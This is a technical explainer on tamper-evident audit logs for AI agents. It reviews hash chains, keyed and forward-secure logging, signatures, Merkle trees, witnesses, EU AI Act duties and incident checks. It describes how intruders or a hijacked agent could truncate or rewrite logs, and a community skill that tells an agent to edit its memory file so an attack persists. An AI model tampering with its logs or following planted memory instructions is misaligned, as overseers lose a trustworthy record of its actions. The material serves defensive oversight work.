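Removing every agent identifier sharply reduced performance. Agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while the comparison methods scored 0% to 4.2%. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is impressive only if the metric requires more than one correct label. The other methods' near-zero scores suggest that it does.

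At best, the method recovers only the authorship of text. It can't show what arguments a tool received or whether anyone approved the call. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't check policies or repair altered records. It has to be running before the incident, on a model whose word choice the operator can influence. Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and haven't yet audited one deployed system from start to finish.

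### When a log exists but lacks the evidence

A company may have traces, signed ledgers and valid schemas and still be unable to explain a particular decision. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that having a log means having the evidence, and introduces a benchmark to measure it.

The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases covering eight kinds of record, including workflow graphs, delegation tokens and firewall logs. Each case concerns one decision by an agent, with questions about who acted, on whose authority, what the action was, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data it touched, which versions were running, and how strongly the record supports each answer. Solozobov keeps all the necessary evidence in only eight cases and damages the others in seven set ways, for example by removing the policy record or making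 two identities conflict.

He then tests simple rules for judging whether the evidence is sufficient. An overclaim is a verdict of "sufficient" when necessary evidence is missing or conflicting.

| Rule for accepting the evidence | Cases accepted, of 64 | Overclaims, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| The record matches a valid schema | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 (50%) |
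| A full checklist of documents exists | 8 | 0 |
| The validator for that record type passes | 8 | 0 |

The headline percentages follow closely from the design, because each kind of damage accounts for eight cases and each rule was either right or wrong on all eight. The trace rule failed for six kinds of damage, which gives 48 cases. The figures therefore reflect how many kinds of damage leave a trace in place. They do not measure how often such damage happens in real deployments, as Solozobov acknowledges. The pattern of failures is more useful than the percentages. The three simplest rules all failed in every case with missing delegation, missing policy records or conflicting identities, so an operator should check those fields first.

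Solozobov's own scoring program checked each property separately and never overclaimed. It was designed to return "insufficient" by default, and it assessed only 56.25% of individual properties correctly. It was right only 25% of the time on the boundary of the action, meaning what the agent requested and what it was allowed to do. Deciding that a log is inadequate is evidently easier than identifying what is missing. The checklist and the validators also avoided overclaiming, so the results don't show that checking each property separately gives a better overall verdict than they do.

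Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, measured completeness in a running system. They compared an ordinary setup, with user roles and a list of permitted tools, against a runtime that checks each action for identity, data sensitivity, budget, approval and delegation together. The workload had 1,936 events. An event counted as complete if the log held every field required for it:

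$$\text{audit completeness} = \frac{\text{events with every required field}}{\text{all events}}$$

Completeness rose from 71.9% to 98.6%, so the number of incomplete events fell from about 544 to about 27. However, the new runtime increased the median time to authorise an action from 38 to 71 milliseconds, task completion dropped from 90.7% to 86.9%, and the share of safe actions held up doubled to 4.2%. These drawbacks come from all the extra checks combined, so they don't isolate the effect of better logging.

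Part of the gain may come from how Tripathi and colleagues define a complete record. Their list of evidence includes budget and delegation state, which the new runtime has to compute anyway and a simpler system may never compute. A completeness score also depends entirely on which items are on the list. The sample record in their paper, which is only a sketch, has the actor, the decision, the approval and a fingerprint of the result, but no time, arguments or policy version. An investigator could have a log with every field in the sample and still be unable to establish which policy was in force.

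Their metric also measures whether a field is present, not whether it is correct. Mislabelled documents and out-of-date service descriptions caused some of the unsafe actions that the runtime let through, and a record can copy a wrong label exactly.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

The recorder has to observe each call directly, at a point every call must pass through, to avoid storing false entries like those in the July transcripts. The enforcement point meets this requirement and also has access to the decision and the policy version.

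An agent may be able to tamper with a log recorder that runs beside it. The recorder should run under an account that the agent's commands can't use, and the agent should have no permission to change or delete stored entries. Copies should also go to another machine as soon as possible. Signing the log after an incident doesn't replace these protections, because the signature can't show that nobody changed the log before it was signed.

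A gateway can also log only the request, which may reveal little about its effect. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw and found a community-made skill containing a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. The gateway could log that command in full, but an investigator still wouldn't know what the script did. Any tool that can run arbitrary code therefore needs a second record from the sandbox, the operating system or the network. The scan also found a skill that told the agent to edit `MEMORY.md`, which shapes its behaviour in later sessions. The log should include changes to such files, even when they look like routine writing, because they can let an attack continue into later sessions.

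The operator must also decide what happens when the recorder fails. PRISM may let the action run unrecorded, which is tolerable for reading a public web page. Blocking the call until logging works again is safer for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

### Secrets and personal data in the log

Recording the full arguments of tool calls makes a log more useful to investigators but also worth stealing, because the arguments can contain passwords, customer records and private messages. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with data-protection rules that require organisations to collect no more data than they need. They suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording but don't test which of these preserve enough information for an audit.

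Passwords and access keys should never enter the log. The sample record gives only the credential's name, `mail-key-07`, so responders know what to revoke but a thief gets nothing usable. The gateway should remove secrets before it computes the record's fingerprint, since removing them afterwards would look like tampering. It should apply the same filter to results, because a command or a web page can return a password even when nobody requested one.

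The operator can protect personal data by splitting the record. The fields that rules depend on stay in the main log, where investigators can search them. Message bodies and other bulky or sensitive content go into an encrypted store with tighter access, and the log keeps a reference (`vault:9c1e` in the sample) and a fingerprint of the content. The list of fields for each rule shows what must stay readable. If the company redacted the recipient's address completely, nobody could check the rule on outside emails, but keeping only the domain might be enough.

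Storing only a fingerprint of a value reveals less, but an investigator can use it only to confirm a value they already suspect. It also protects short values poorly, because someone who steals the log can compute the fingerprint of every possible phone number and look for a match. An HMAC prevents this as long as its key is stored separately from the log.

Deleting a person's content is difficult in a log designed to reveal deletions. One solution is to encrypt each person's content under a separate key and destroy the key when the content must be deleted. The encrypted data stays in the log, so the log still verifies, but nobody can read that person's content. Before the system goes live, the operator's lawyers need to assess whether this counts as erasure under data-protection law.

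### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in some regulated products. An agent that only sorts its owner's mail would normally not count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits their purpose. It doesn't list fields for tool calls, so an operator can't use it as a record schema.

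Providers, the companies that develop a system and market it under their own name, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* allows other laws, especially on personal data, to set a different period. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. In both cases, the right period depends on the system's purpose and may be longer. Services Australia heard about the intrusion into its portal after 84 days, when a log kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted.

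These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compliance had become harder than expected because technical standards and national arrangements were late.

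Article 73 deals with serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A deployer must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The appliedAI Institute notes that if the deployer can't reach the provider, the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties under Article 73.

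As adopted in 2024, Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that may affect later analysis of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. Like the logging duties, the article covers only high-risk systems, but it belongs to a different chapter, so its formal start date needs a separate check.

This rule affects recovery because a new policy changes how the system behaves. The wording is about investigations, and it may not stop an operator from imposing an emergency restriction while harm continues. The cautious course is to save the log, the old policy, the prompts, the configuration and the model version before changing anything, and to inform the authority before running experiments on the affected system.

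## Making changes to the log detectable

A hash chain is the way to detect changes to an agent's log that takes the fewest resources, but it misses some changes. Secret keys, signatures and copies held elsewhere can help detect some of these.

### A chain of four records

Suppose an agent reads a customer's file, emails it to an outside address, deletes the draft and tells its owner it has finished. The logger writes four records and stores each with its chained fingerprint, $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$. Record 1 has no predecessor, so $h_0$ is a fixed starting value such as a block of zeros. The fingerprints below are invented and have four hexadecimal digits instead of the 64 that SHA-256 produces.

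| Record | Content | Stored fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read customer file 5512 | `3fa1` |
| 2 | Email file to an outside address | `9c07` |
| 3 | Delete draft | `e52b` |
| 4 | Report task complete | `71d8` |

A checking program starts from $h_0$, recomputes each fingerprint in turn and compares it with the stored one. An intruder could try to tamper with this log in several ways.

| What the intruder does | What the checker sees |
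|---|---|
| Changes the address in record 2 | Failure at record 2: the computed fingerprint is `0b6e`, but the stored one is `9c07` |
| Also stores `0b6e` with record 2 | Failure at record 3, because its fingerprint depended on `9c07` |
| Removes record 2 and leaves the rest alone | Failure at the record after the gap |
| Changes record 2 and recomputes all later fingerprints | No failure; the last fingerprint is now `c19a` |
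| Deletes record 4 | No failure; the log has three records and ends in `e52b` |

The chain exposes accidental changes and careless edits, but it does not detect two attacks. An attacker can edit a record and then recompute the fingerprints, or cut records off the end of the log (truncation). Truncation breaks no link because no remaining fingerprint depends on the missing records.

Both attacks change the log head, which is the fingerprint of the newest record. The head and the number of records together determine the whole log, so a checker who had earlier written down "4 records, `71d8`" would catch either attack. The difficulty is keeping that note where the intruder can't change it.

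A chain also needs a single writer. If two processes read the same head and each add a record to it, the chain splits, and the log fails its check even though no one has tampered with it. According to Li, PRISM has an option to avoid this by having its dashboard pass audit entries to the plugin instead of writing them itself.

### Adding a secret key

The logger can prevent outsiders from recomputing the chain by storing an HMAC with each record, made with a secret key $K$:

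$$t_i = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(h_i)$$

An intruder without the key can compute a new fingerprint for an altered record 2 but can't produce the matching $t_2$, so the check fails there. The check doesn't detect truncation, however. If the intruder deletes record 4, the first three records keep their genuine HMACs and the shortened log passes.

The logger needs $K$ every time it writes, so the key must be available on the logging machine. In Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for its agent governance software, the program that records the agent's actions also receives the HMAC key. This protects against someone who can reach only the log file, such as a storage administrator or someone who steals a backup.

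An intruder who takes over the logging process also gets the key. In the four-record example, this intruder or a dishonest operator can replace the outside address with an internal one, recompute $h_2$ to $h_4$ and $t_2$ to $t_4$, and leave a log that passes every check.

### Replacing and erasing keys

The logger can limit the damage from a stolen key by using a new key for every record. It derives each key from the one before and then erases the old one:

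$$A_{i+1} = H(A_i)$$

Nobody can practically run $H$ backwards, so an attacker who steals $A_5$ can compute $A_6$ and all later keys but not $A_4$. Cryptographers call this property forward security. In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, Bellare and Yee (2001) studied it for systems that use shared secret keys, including audit logs. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) built a full logging protocol on the same idea in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

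In that protocol, the logging machine shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere, which can derive all the later keys and check the whole log. If an intruder breaks in after record 4, the logging machine holds only the key $A_5$. The intruder can't forge a new version of record 2, because that requires $A_2$.

The intruder can still delete record 4 but can't replace it, because a new fourth record would need $A_4$. The shortened log must either stop at record 3 or fail its check at the next record. Without key replacement, the intruder could truncate the log and then add new records that pass the check.

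Records written after the break-in have no protection. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. The attacker can also create future entries, because the current key yields all the later ones, so the sentence in their paper that says otherwise can't be right. A record written just before the break-in is exposed as well if the logger hasn't yet erased the key it used.

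If a log ends early, an intruder might have truncated it or the logger might have crashed. To help tell these apart, the logger writes a closing record and erases the last key when it shuts down normally. An intruder who cuts the log back can't write a valid closing record at the earlier position. The exchange with the trusted machine at startup also prevents an intruder from deleting the entire log and claiming that logging never started. If an agent's log stops at 14:07 with no closing record, the operator should investigate, although a power cut would look the same.

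The protocol also encrypts each record under a key derived from $A_i$ and the record's type. An intruder therefore can't read old records on the machine, which matters for agent logs that contain customer data. The trusted machine can give a reviewer the keys for only some types of record. The reviewer can read those records but can't change them without detection, because the reviewer can't derive the log's authentication keys from the encryption keys.

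All of this depends on the logger erasing its old keys. A backup or a snapshot of a virtual machine may contain an earlier key, and an intruder who finds it can forge every log entry from that point on. Python and TypeScript, which many agent tools use, also give developers little control over when the computer overwrites old values in memory.

Schneier and Kelsey were thinking of devices that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They note that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one should simply send each log record there as soon as it is written. Most agent gateways have such a connection, so erased keys mainly protect the records that haven't been sent yet.

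### Signatures that outsiders can check

The trusted machine in this protocol holds the first key, so it could forge the entire log, and anyone else who wants to check the log has to rely on it. Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, separated creating a log from verifying it, which lets outsiders check the log without gaining the power to write it. With a digital signature, the logger can sign the record count $n$ and the log head together:

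$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(n \,\|\, h_n)$$

Here $sk$ is the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the chain, compare the result with the signed head and check the signature. One signature covers all the records up to the signed head.

An intruder who steals the private key can rewrite the log, just as with a stolen HMAC key, and replacing keys helps here too. The logger generates a new key pair, signs the new public key with the old private key, and erases the old private key. An outsider who has the first public key can follow these signatures to the current public key.

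Another option is to keep the private key in a separate device that signs on request. An intruder can request signatures while controlling the gateway but can't extract the key. The device should reject any count lower than the last one it signed, so that an intruder can't use it to sign a truncated log.

Neither arrangement stops an operator who controls the keys from the start. The operator can write a second log, sign it and show a customer whichever version looks better, and both signatures will be valid. The customer also has to get the public key from a reliable source, because a forger can supply a fake log with a matching key.

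### Merkle trees

A customer may want to confirm that one record is in an operator's log of a million. With a hash chain, the operator has to hand over that record and every later one so that the customer can recompute the head. This is slow and reveals other customers' records.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains (the root). For four records:

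$$a = H(r_1),\quad b = H(r_2),\quad c = H(r_3),\quad d = H(r_4)$$

$$e = H(a \,\|\, b),\quad f = H(c \,\|\, d),\quad \text{root} = H(e \,\|\, f)$$

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the operator gives the customer the record together with $a$ and $f$. The customer computes $b$ from the record, $e$ from $a$ and $b$, and the root from $e$ and $f$. If the result matches a root the customer already trusts, record 2 is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and it reveals only fingerprints of the other records.

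A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with an older one. Suppose the log grows to six records and $g$ is the combined fingerprint of records 5 and 6. The new root is

$$\text{root}_6 = H(\text{root}_4 \,\|\, g)$$

A customer who saved $\text{root}_4$ needs only $g$ to check this. If the operator has changed record 2 since then, nobody can practically find a $g$ that makes the saved root consistent with the new root. When the older log's length isn't a power of two, the proof needs a few more fingerprints but works the same way.

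Crosby and Wallach described tamper-evident logs with both kinds of proof in 2009. Certificate Transparency, a public system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity, works the same way. It also adds one marker byte to records and a different one to inner nodes before hashing, so nobody can pass off an inner node as a record.

The number of levels in the tree grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For a million records, $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$ is about 19.9, so the tree has at most 20 levels above the records.

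| Task, for 1,000,000 records | Hash chain | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that one record is included | That record and every later one, up to 1,000,000 records | The record and at most 20 fingerprints (640 bytes) |
| Prove that an older log is unchanged | Every record added since | At most 21 fingerprints (672 bytes) |
| Recompute the whole log | 1,000,000 hashes | 1,999,999 hashes |

A complete check takes about twice as much hashing with the tree, so an operator who always checks the whole log privately gains little from using it. The tree is more useful when outsiders check individual records or compare roots regularly.

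An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but it can't show that some other record is absent. To establish that an agent sent only one outside email, an investigator still needs the complete log. The proof is also only as trustworthy as the root it is checked against, because an operator who rewrites the log can build a new tree and produce valid proofs from it. Microsoft's toolkit returns the root along with the proof, but an auditor should compare that root with one obtained earlier by another route.

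The Merkle tree in Microsoft's log doesn't itself prevent someone from removing entries. Someone with control of the process could build a new tree without the unwanted entry, and only comparing its root with a saved root from the original tree would reveal the change. Microsoft's tutorial states that entries cannot be removed, which may be true of the functions the software offers.

### The test of 2,000 deletions

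In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) measured how much a saved head helps. In the proposed design, a central policy engine decides on each agent action and produces a signed, chained record of the decision. Tallam built the core of the engine and tested it with simulated agents.

In each of 2,000 trials, the test deleted one record at a random position from a finished log. The checker caught 1,764 of the deletions (88.2%) using the chain alone. It caught all 2,000 when it also had an attested head, a separately confirmed copy of the newest fingerprint.

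Tallam attributes the 236 misses to deletions of the last record. Deleting any earlier record breaks the next one's link, but deleting the last record breaks no link because no record follows it. In a log of $n$ records, a random deletion removes the last one with probability $1/n$.

| Records in each log | Expected misses in 2,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 4 | 500 |
| 8 | 250 |
| 9 | 222 |
| 100 | 20 |
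| 10,000 | 0.2 |

The 236 observed misses fall between the formula's values for eight and nine records. Tallam doesn't give the log length for this test, so the formula can't be checked against the actual length. Under the formula, a miss rate of 11.8% implies about 8.5 records per log if all the logs were the same length. If the lengths varied, 8.5 is their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to short logs.

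The 88.2% therefore depends on the length of the test logs and would be close to 100% for longer ones. Neither figure gives the chance of catching an intruder, because an intruder wouldn't delete at random. Someone hiding their latest actions would cut the end of the log, which a bare chain would never detect. The test also left the remaining fingerprints unchanged, whereas a competent intruder would recompute them.

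The perfect score with an attested head also depended on the attestation covering the last record. Otherwise, the checker would have missed deletions of that record. But in a running system, the agent keeps adding records after each attestation.

### Anchors and witnesses

An anchor (a saved log head) should also include the record count. The checker recomputes the chain up to that count and compares the result with the saved head. If an anchor was saved at record 5,000, this comparison will fail if anyone changes, removes or reorders any of the first 5,000 records, even if they have all the keys.

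Records written since the last anchor are still vulnerable. If a group of agents writes 50 records a second and the gateway saves an anchor every minute, up to 3,000 records may be unanchored at any moment. An intruder who takes over the gateway can delete those records from the end of the log, and can also rewrite them if the logger uses one fixed key. If the logger replaces its keys and erases the old ones, the intruder can still delete unanchored records written before the break-in but can't rewrite them.

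Anchoring more often narrows the window and takes little storage. A SHA-256 head and an eight-byte count take 40 bytes, so one anchor every five seconds takes less than 700 kilobytes a day. In this example, it would reduce the window to 250 records. The gateway can also save an anchor just before a payment, a deletion or a policy change, and wait for confirmation before it lets the action run. This adds a network delay to those actions, but the intruder can no longer remove the record of the decision unnoticed.

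An anchor on the same disk as the log gives little protection, because an intruder can replace both. Li doesn't specify where PRISM keeps its anchors. An operator should copy them to another machine, where the gateway's account can add anchors but not change them.

That machine protects the operator against an intruder, but a customer still has to trust the operator. A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores log heads. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package that uses a witness to periodically store the number of records and the head. The witness doesn't see the records, so a company can use one without sharing customer data.

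A witness that stores only these two values can't tell whether a new head continues the old log. If the operator rewrites the log and submits the new head, nobody can detect the change until someone checks the full log against the earlier head. With a Merkle tree, the operator can send a consistency proof with each new root, and the witness can reject a rewritten log immediately.

Witnesses can also expose an operator who shows different logs to different customers. If every customer compares the log with the same witness's heads, at most one version can match. If customers use separate witnesses, the witnesses need to compare heads with each other.

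Schneier and Kelsey proposed an early version of this, in which logging machines record each other's heads in their own logs. An intruder who rewrote one log would have to rewrite the others as well. A company with several gateways could do this cheaply, but it would help less if a single administrator account controlled all the gateways.

An intruder can also stop heads from reaching the witness. Tallam lists this as a remaining risk, along with theft of the signing key. Heads should therefore go to the witness on a fixed schedule, even when the agents are idle, and the witness should alert someone other than the gateway's administrator if one doesn't arrive.

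Deleting old logs takes some planning because the chain normally starts at the first record. Tallam says operators must either keep enough proof material to verify the remaining records or accept a date before which nobody can check the log. With a plain chain, the operator can save the head at the deletion point and use it as the starting value for the rest. An anchor or witness should already hold that head. Otherwise, the operator could cut off the beginning of the log and choose a convenient new start.

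### Actions that never reached the log

All these methods apply only after a record is written. If the agent sends an email and the logger never records it, the chain links the previous action's record directly to the next one, with no gap. Every signature is still valid, and the witness stores a correct head for an incomplete log.

In *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. (2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey states the same limit, that cryptographic audit logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them. Even an honest machine's log can be missing records, as when PRISM keeps enforcing its policy while log delivery is failing.

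Zorz writes that a chain can't prove that every record was written, and that a witness is needed to solve this problem. A witness solves only part of it, because it can expose the deletion of records but not a failure to write them. If the operator deletes Tuesday's records on Wednesday and recomputes the chain, the new chain won't match the heads that the witness stored on Tuesday. If the software was logging nothing on Tuesday, there will be no mismatch to detect.

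Numbering the records doesn't solve this either, because the logger assigns numbers only to the records it writes. The investigator has to compare the log with something the logger didn't produce, such as the mail provider's list of sent messages, a cloud provider's bill or the network traffic leaving the machine. If the mail provider lists 212 messages and the log has 209, three actions are missing from the log, even if the chain check passes.

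### Who holds the keys in four systems

PRISM and halo-record handle keys differently, and two other designs differ from both. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a working system that runs agents in hardware-protected memory that the cloud provider can't read. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a file format for exporting an agent session's log so that others can check it.

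| System | Protection | Who holds the keys | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Hash chain, HMACs, anchors | The operator's machine; exact access to the HMAC key not stated | Holders of the HMAC key, normally the operator |
| Omega | Tamper-evident log in a protected virtual machine | Omega's trusted software, as the design implies | The user, who also checks a hardware report on the software |
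| halo-record | Hash chain, optional witness | Nobody; the chain has no key | Anyone with the file; a witness is needed to expose a recomputed chain |
| AIVS | Hash chain, optional signature | Whoever exports the session | Anyone with the file; a trusted public key is needed to identify the signer |

**PRISM**'s installer creates the software's secrets on the machine where it runs. Li cites Schneier and Kelsey's work but doesn't describe replacing and erasing keys in PRISM. Unless an operator adds key replacement and erasure, an intruder who steals the HMAC key may be able to rewrite every log entry made since the last anchor stored out of the intruder's reach.

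**Omega** is designed for users who don't trust their cloud provider. Bodea and colleagues assume the attacker controls the host's operating system, network and storage. The processor isolates Omega's memory from the host and divides it into privilege levels. Agents run at the lowest level, below the software that checks policies and writes the log, so a hijacked agent can't use its access to edit the log.

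When a task finishes, Omega returns the result and the log together. The user can also request an attestation report, which is evidence from the hardware about what software is running. Bodea and colleagues list freshness among their requirements for the log, which would prevent the host from presenting an old, shorter copy as current. With this design, the user trusts the chip makers and Omega's own code instead of the cloud company. The design does not cover physical attacks, leaks through side channels such as timing, or denial of service. It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as it did when Omega validated it, so it offers no defence if someone compromises that component later.

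**halo-record** is a small Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside the agent. Checking its chain requires no key or account, but anyone who can edit the file can also recompute the chain. halo-record would rank below a signed log on Nian and colleagues' integrity scale, yet with an independent witness it protects a customer against the operator better than a signature from the operator's own key does.

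According to Zorz, most of halo-record's adopters are still trying it out, and Kuan plans to fund the work by selling a hosted witness service. If the recorder runs inside an agent that can run code, the agent can access it. The package can instead import records from gateway logs, which is safer where available. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw arguments, so investigators need a separate copy to read the arguments.

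**AIVS** is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. It isn't an adopted standard, and its first version expired in September 2026. An exported session is one compressed file containing the log, a description of the session, a public key, an optional signature and a Python program that checks the chain.

Each fingerprint in the proposal is a hash of the record number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous fingerprint. The hash leaves out the tool's inputs, outputs and errors, which is a serious flaw because someone could change the recipient of an email from an outside address to an internal one and the chain would still verify. Stone writes that changing any field is detectable, but also that shortening the output doesn't affect the chain because the hash excludes it.

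The checking procedure has a second gap. One part recomputes the chain from the log, and another checks the signature on a session fingerprint stored in a separate file. As Stone specifies them, neither part recomputes the fingerprint from the log and compares it with the signed one. A program that followed both parts literally would accept a truncated or completely rewritten log alongside the original signature. The comparison is easy to add, and operators using the format should make sure their software does it.

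The signature check is also optional. Python's standard library can't verify these signatures, so on a plain installation the program skips the check and can still report success. Stone acknowledges that the public key in the file is self-asserted, so a forger can insert a new key and sign with it. The checking program comes from the same party as the log, so an auditor should use a copy of the program obtained separately and a public key that the operator published before the incident.

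## Checking the log after an incident

An intruder may have gained access to both the log and the program that checks it, so the operator has to move the evidence off the affected machine before anyone tests it. If the agent is still doing harm, the operator should contain it first and record exactly when the containment happened and what it interrupted.

1. Stop every job that rotates, compresses or deletes logs. Don't restart the logger yet.
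2. Copy the log to read-only storage, together with the policy in force, the gateway's configuration and the session transcripts. Compute a SHA-256 fingerprint of each copy and write down who made it and when.
3. Get the last saved log head and record count, and all earlier anchors, directly from the machine or witness that holds them.
4. Move to a clean machine that the agent could never reach. Install the checking program from its publisher instead of copying it from the gateway, and fetch the key from wherever the operator keeps the master copy.
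5. Recompute the hash chain from the first record to the last, checking any HMACs or signatures along the way.
6. Compare the log's fingerprint at each anchored position with the saved anchor.
7. Compare the number of records with the last saved count.

Restarting the logger too early can hide a deletion. In the agent platform OpenParallax, the logger starts by reading the last line of the log file, then chains new records to it, according to OpenParallax's *Audit*. If an intruder has cut 50 records off the end, the restarted logger continues the chain from the shortened log. Once it has written 50 more records, the count looks right again, and only step 6 reveals the loss. A logger that kept running may still hold the true head in memory, in which case its next record won't link to the shortened file. The recovery procedure in Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, an operator guide for software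 that coordinates agents, also begins with a snapshot before any restart.

Copies of the log need the same protection as the original, since they can hold personal data and details from access tokens, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out.

### A failed check on a short log

Suppose a support agent's log contains the eight records below. The gateway had saved three anchors on another machine: 3 records with head `08be`, 7 records with head `d8a9`, and 9 records with head `60c2`. The fingerprints are invented.

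| Record | Content as found | Stored fingerprint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open ticket 881 | `5a10` | Passes |
| 2 | Read customer file 5512 | `c3d7` | Passes |
| 3 | Draft reply | `08be` | Passes; matches the first anchor |
| 4 | Search customer list | `e471` | Passes |
| 5 | Email list to an internal address | `92fc` | Fails: computed `3d06` |
| 6 | Delete draft | `7b15` | Passes, starting from the stored `92fc` |
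| 7 | Close ticket 881 | `d8a9` | Passes; matches the second anchor |
| 8 | Open ticket 882 | `1f64` | Passes |
| 9 | Missing | | The last anchor counted nine records |

The first break is at record 5. Some checking programs stop there, such as the one described in OpenParallax's *Audit Verification*, which reports only the first violation. The investigator should restart the check from the stored fingerprint after each break, because the later records may still be sound.

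Records 1 to 3 are as the gateway wrote them, since they reproduce an anchor the intruder couldn't change. The second anchor confirms `d8a9`, which depends on records 6 and 7 and the stored fingerprint `92fc`, so those records and `92fc` are also unaltered. Someone therefore changed record 5 after the logger computed `92fc`.

Record 4 is harder to judge because it passes the chain check, but an intruder could have altered it and recomputed `e471`. The link that would have exposed this is the broken one at record 5. An HMAC on record 4 would show whether it was altered, provided the intruder never had the key. An outside copy of record 5 would also show this. Bernstein can send each record to a separate security monitoring system, and its guide recommends comparing the suspect lines with that copy. If the copied record 5, combined with `e471`, produces `92fc`, the copy is the original and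 record 4 is unchanged.

Record 8 has the same problem as record 4, because checking it against its anchor also requires the missing record 9. If someone finds a copy of record 9 that turns `1f64` into `60c2`, both records are genuine.

A log can also pass the chain check everywhere and still fail at an anchor. If the first anchor had matched and the second hadn't, someone would have changed at least one of records 4 to 7 and recomputed the chain from there. Without HMACs or another copy, the investigator couldn't tell which records had changed. If a log has no anchors, an intruder might have rewritten every record before the first visible break, as OpenParallax warns. OpenParallax keeps an optional second copy in a database for fast searches, but the software can rebuild that copy from the main log. An intruder might do the same after changing the log, so agreement between the two copies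 is weak evidence that the log is intact.

### Telling tampering from ordinary faults

Most of the common faults leave a pattern that differs from a deliberate edit.

| Cause | What the check shows | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash during a write | An unfinished last line that the program can't read | The operating system recorded a crash at that moment |
| Two processes writing at once | Two records linked to the same predecessor, or fragments of lines | Both records have valid HMACs, and two writers were running |
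| Changed key | Every HMAC fails on one side of a single point | The old key verifies the failed records, and a change request names who replaced it |
| Restarted logger | A new chain begins partway through | The service manager recorded a restart, and the head before it matches an anchor |
| Clock error | Times jump or run backwards, but the links hold | The time service recorded a correction, and outside logs show the same offset |
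| Changed record format | Every record before a software update fails | The earlier version of the checker accepts them |
| Edit or deletion | A few records fail, numbers are missing, or the count is too low | An outside copy differs in a field that matters |

A fault can destroy evidence in a log even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) had several processes write to one log and found that 9.66% of records were lost with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also torn. Software that reads the log may skip torn lines without a warning, so a separate check has to count them. Locking the file, writing each record in one operation and forcing it to disk cut the losses to zero but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

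Format changes can cause false alarms. The developer of waxseal, a Python library for agent logs, describes a production system that added fields to its hash calculation without changing the version number. Every older record then failed verification. waxseal gives each format its own identifier and reports records in an unknown format as "unverifiable" instead of "broken". Investigators should make the same distinction in their findings.

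Late delivery can also look like tampering. CloudTrail, the activity log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), issues a signed "digest" file every hour that lists the hashes of the latest log files and refers to the previous digest. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that missing digests may arrive out of order after a fault, and the chain of digests can temporarily appear broken. An operator should look for delivery errors and run the check again before declaring an incident.

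An intruder can imitate most of these faults by killing the logger mid-write or restarting it, so a break that looks accidental doesn't rule out malicious activity around that time. When someone stops CloudTrail, its final digest covers events up to the stop command, so investigators can identify the account that issued it. They still need another source for what happened while logging was off.

### Comparing the log with outside records

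A log may pass every check and still lack actions that were never written to it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a preprint that tested this on a small scale, with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Investigators can test completeness against four kinds of record, as long as the agent had no permission to change them.

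| Outside record | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's activity log | Requests made with the agent's credentials | Commands on the agent's own machine |
| Network log | Destinations, times and volumes | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Model provider's usage records | When and how often the model ran | Whether a requested tool call took effect |
| The tool's own log, such as a mail server's | Messages sent or data changed | Anything done through other tools |

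These records also need checking. The AWS validation command starts with the newest digest and works back, confirming each digest's signature and the hashes of the log files it lists. The command works only while the files are in their original location, so investigators should run it before anyone moves them.

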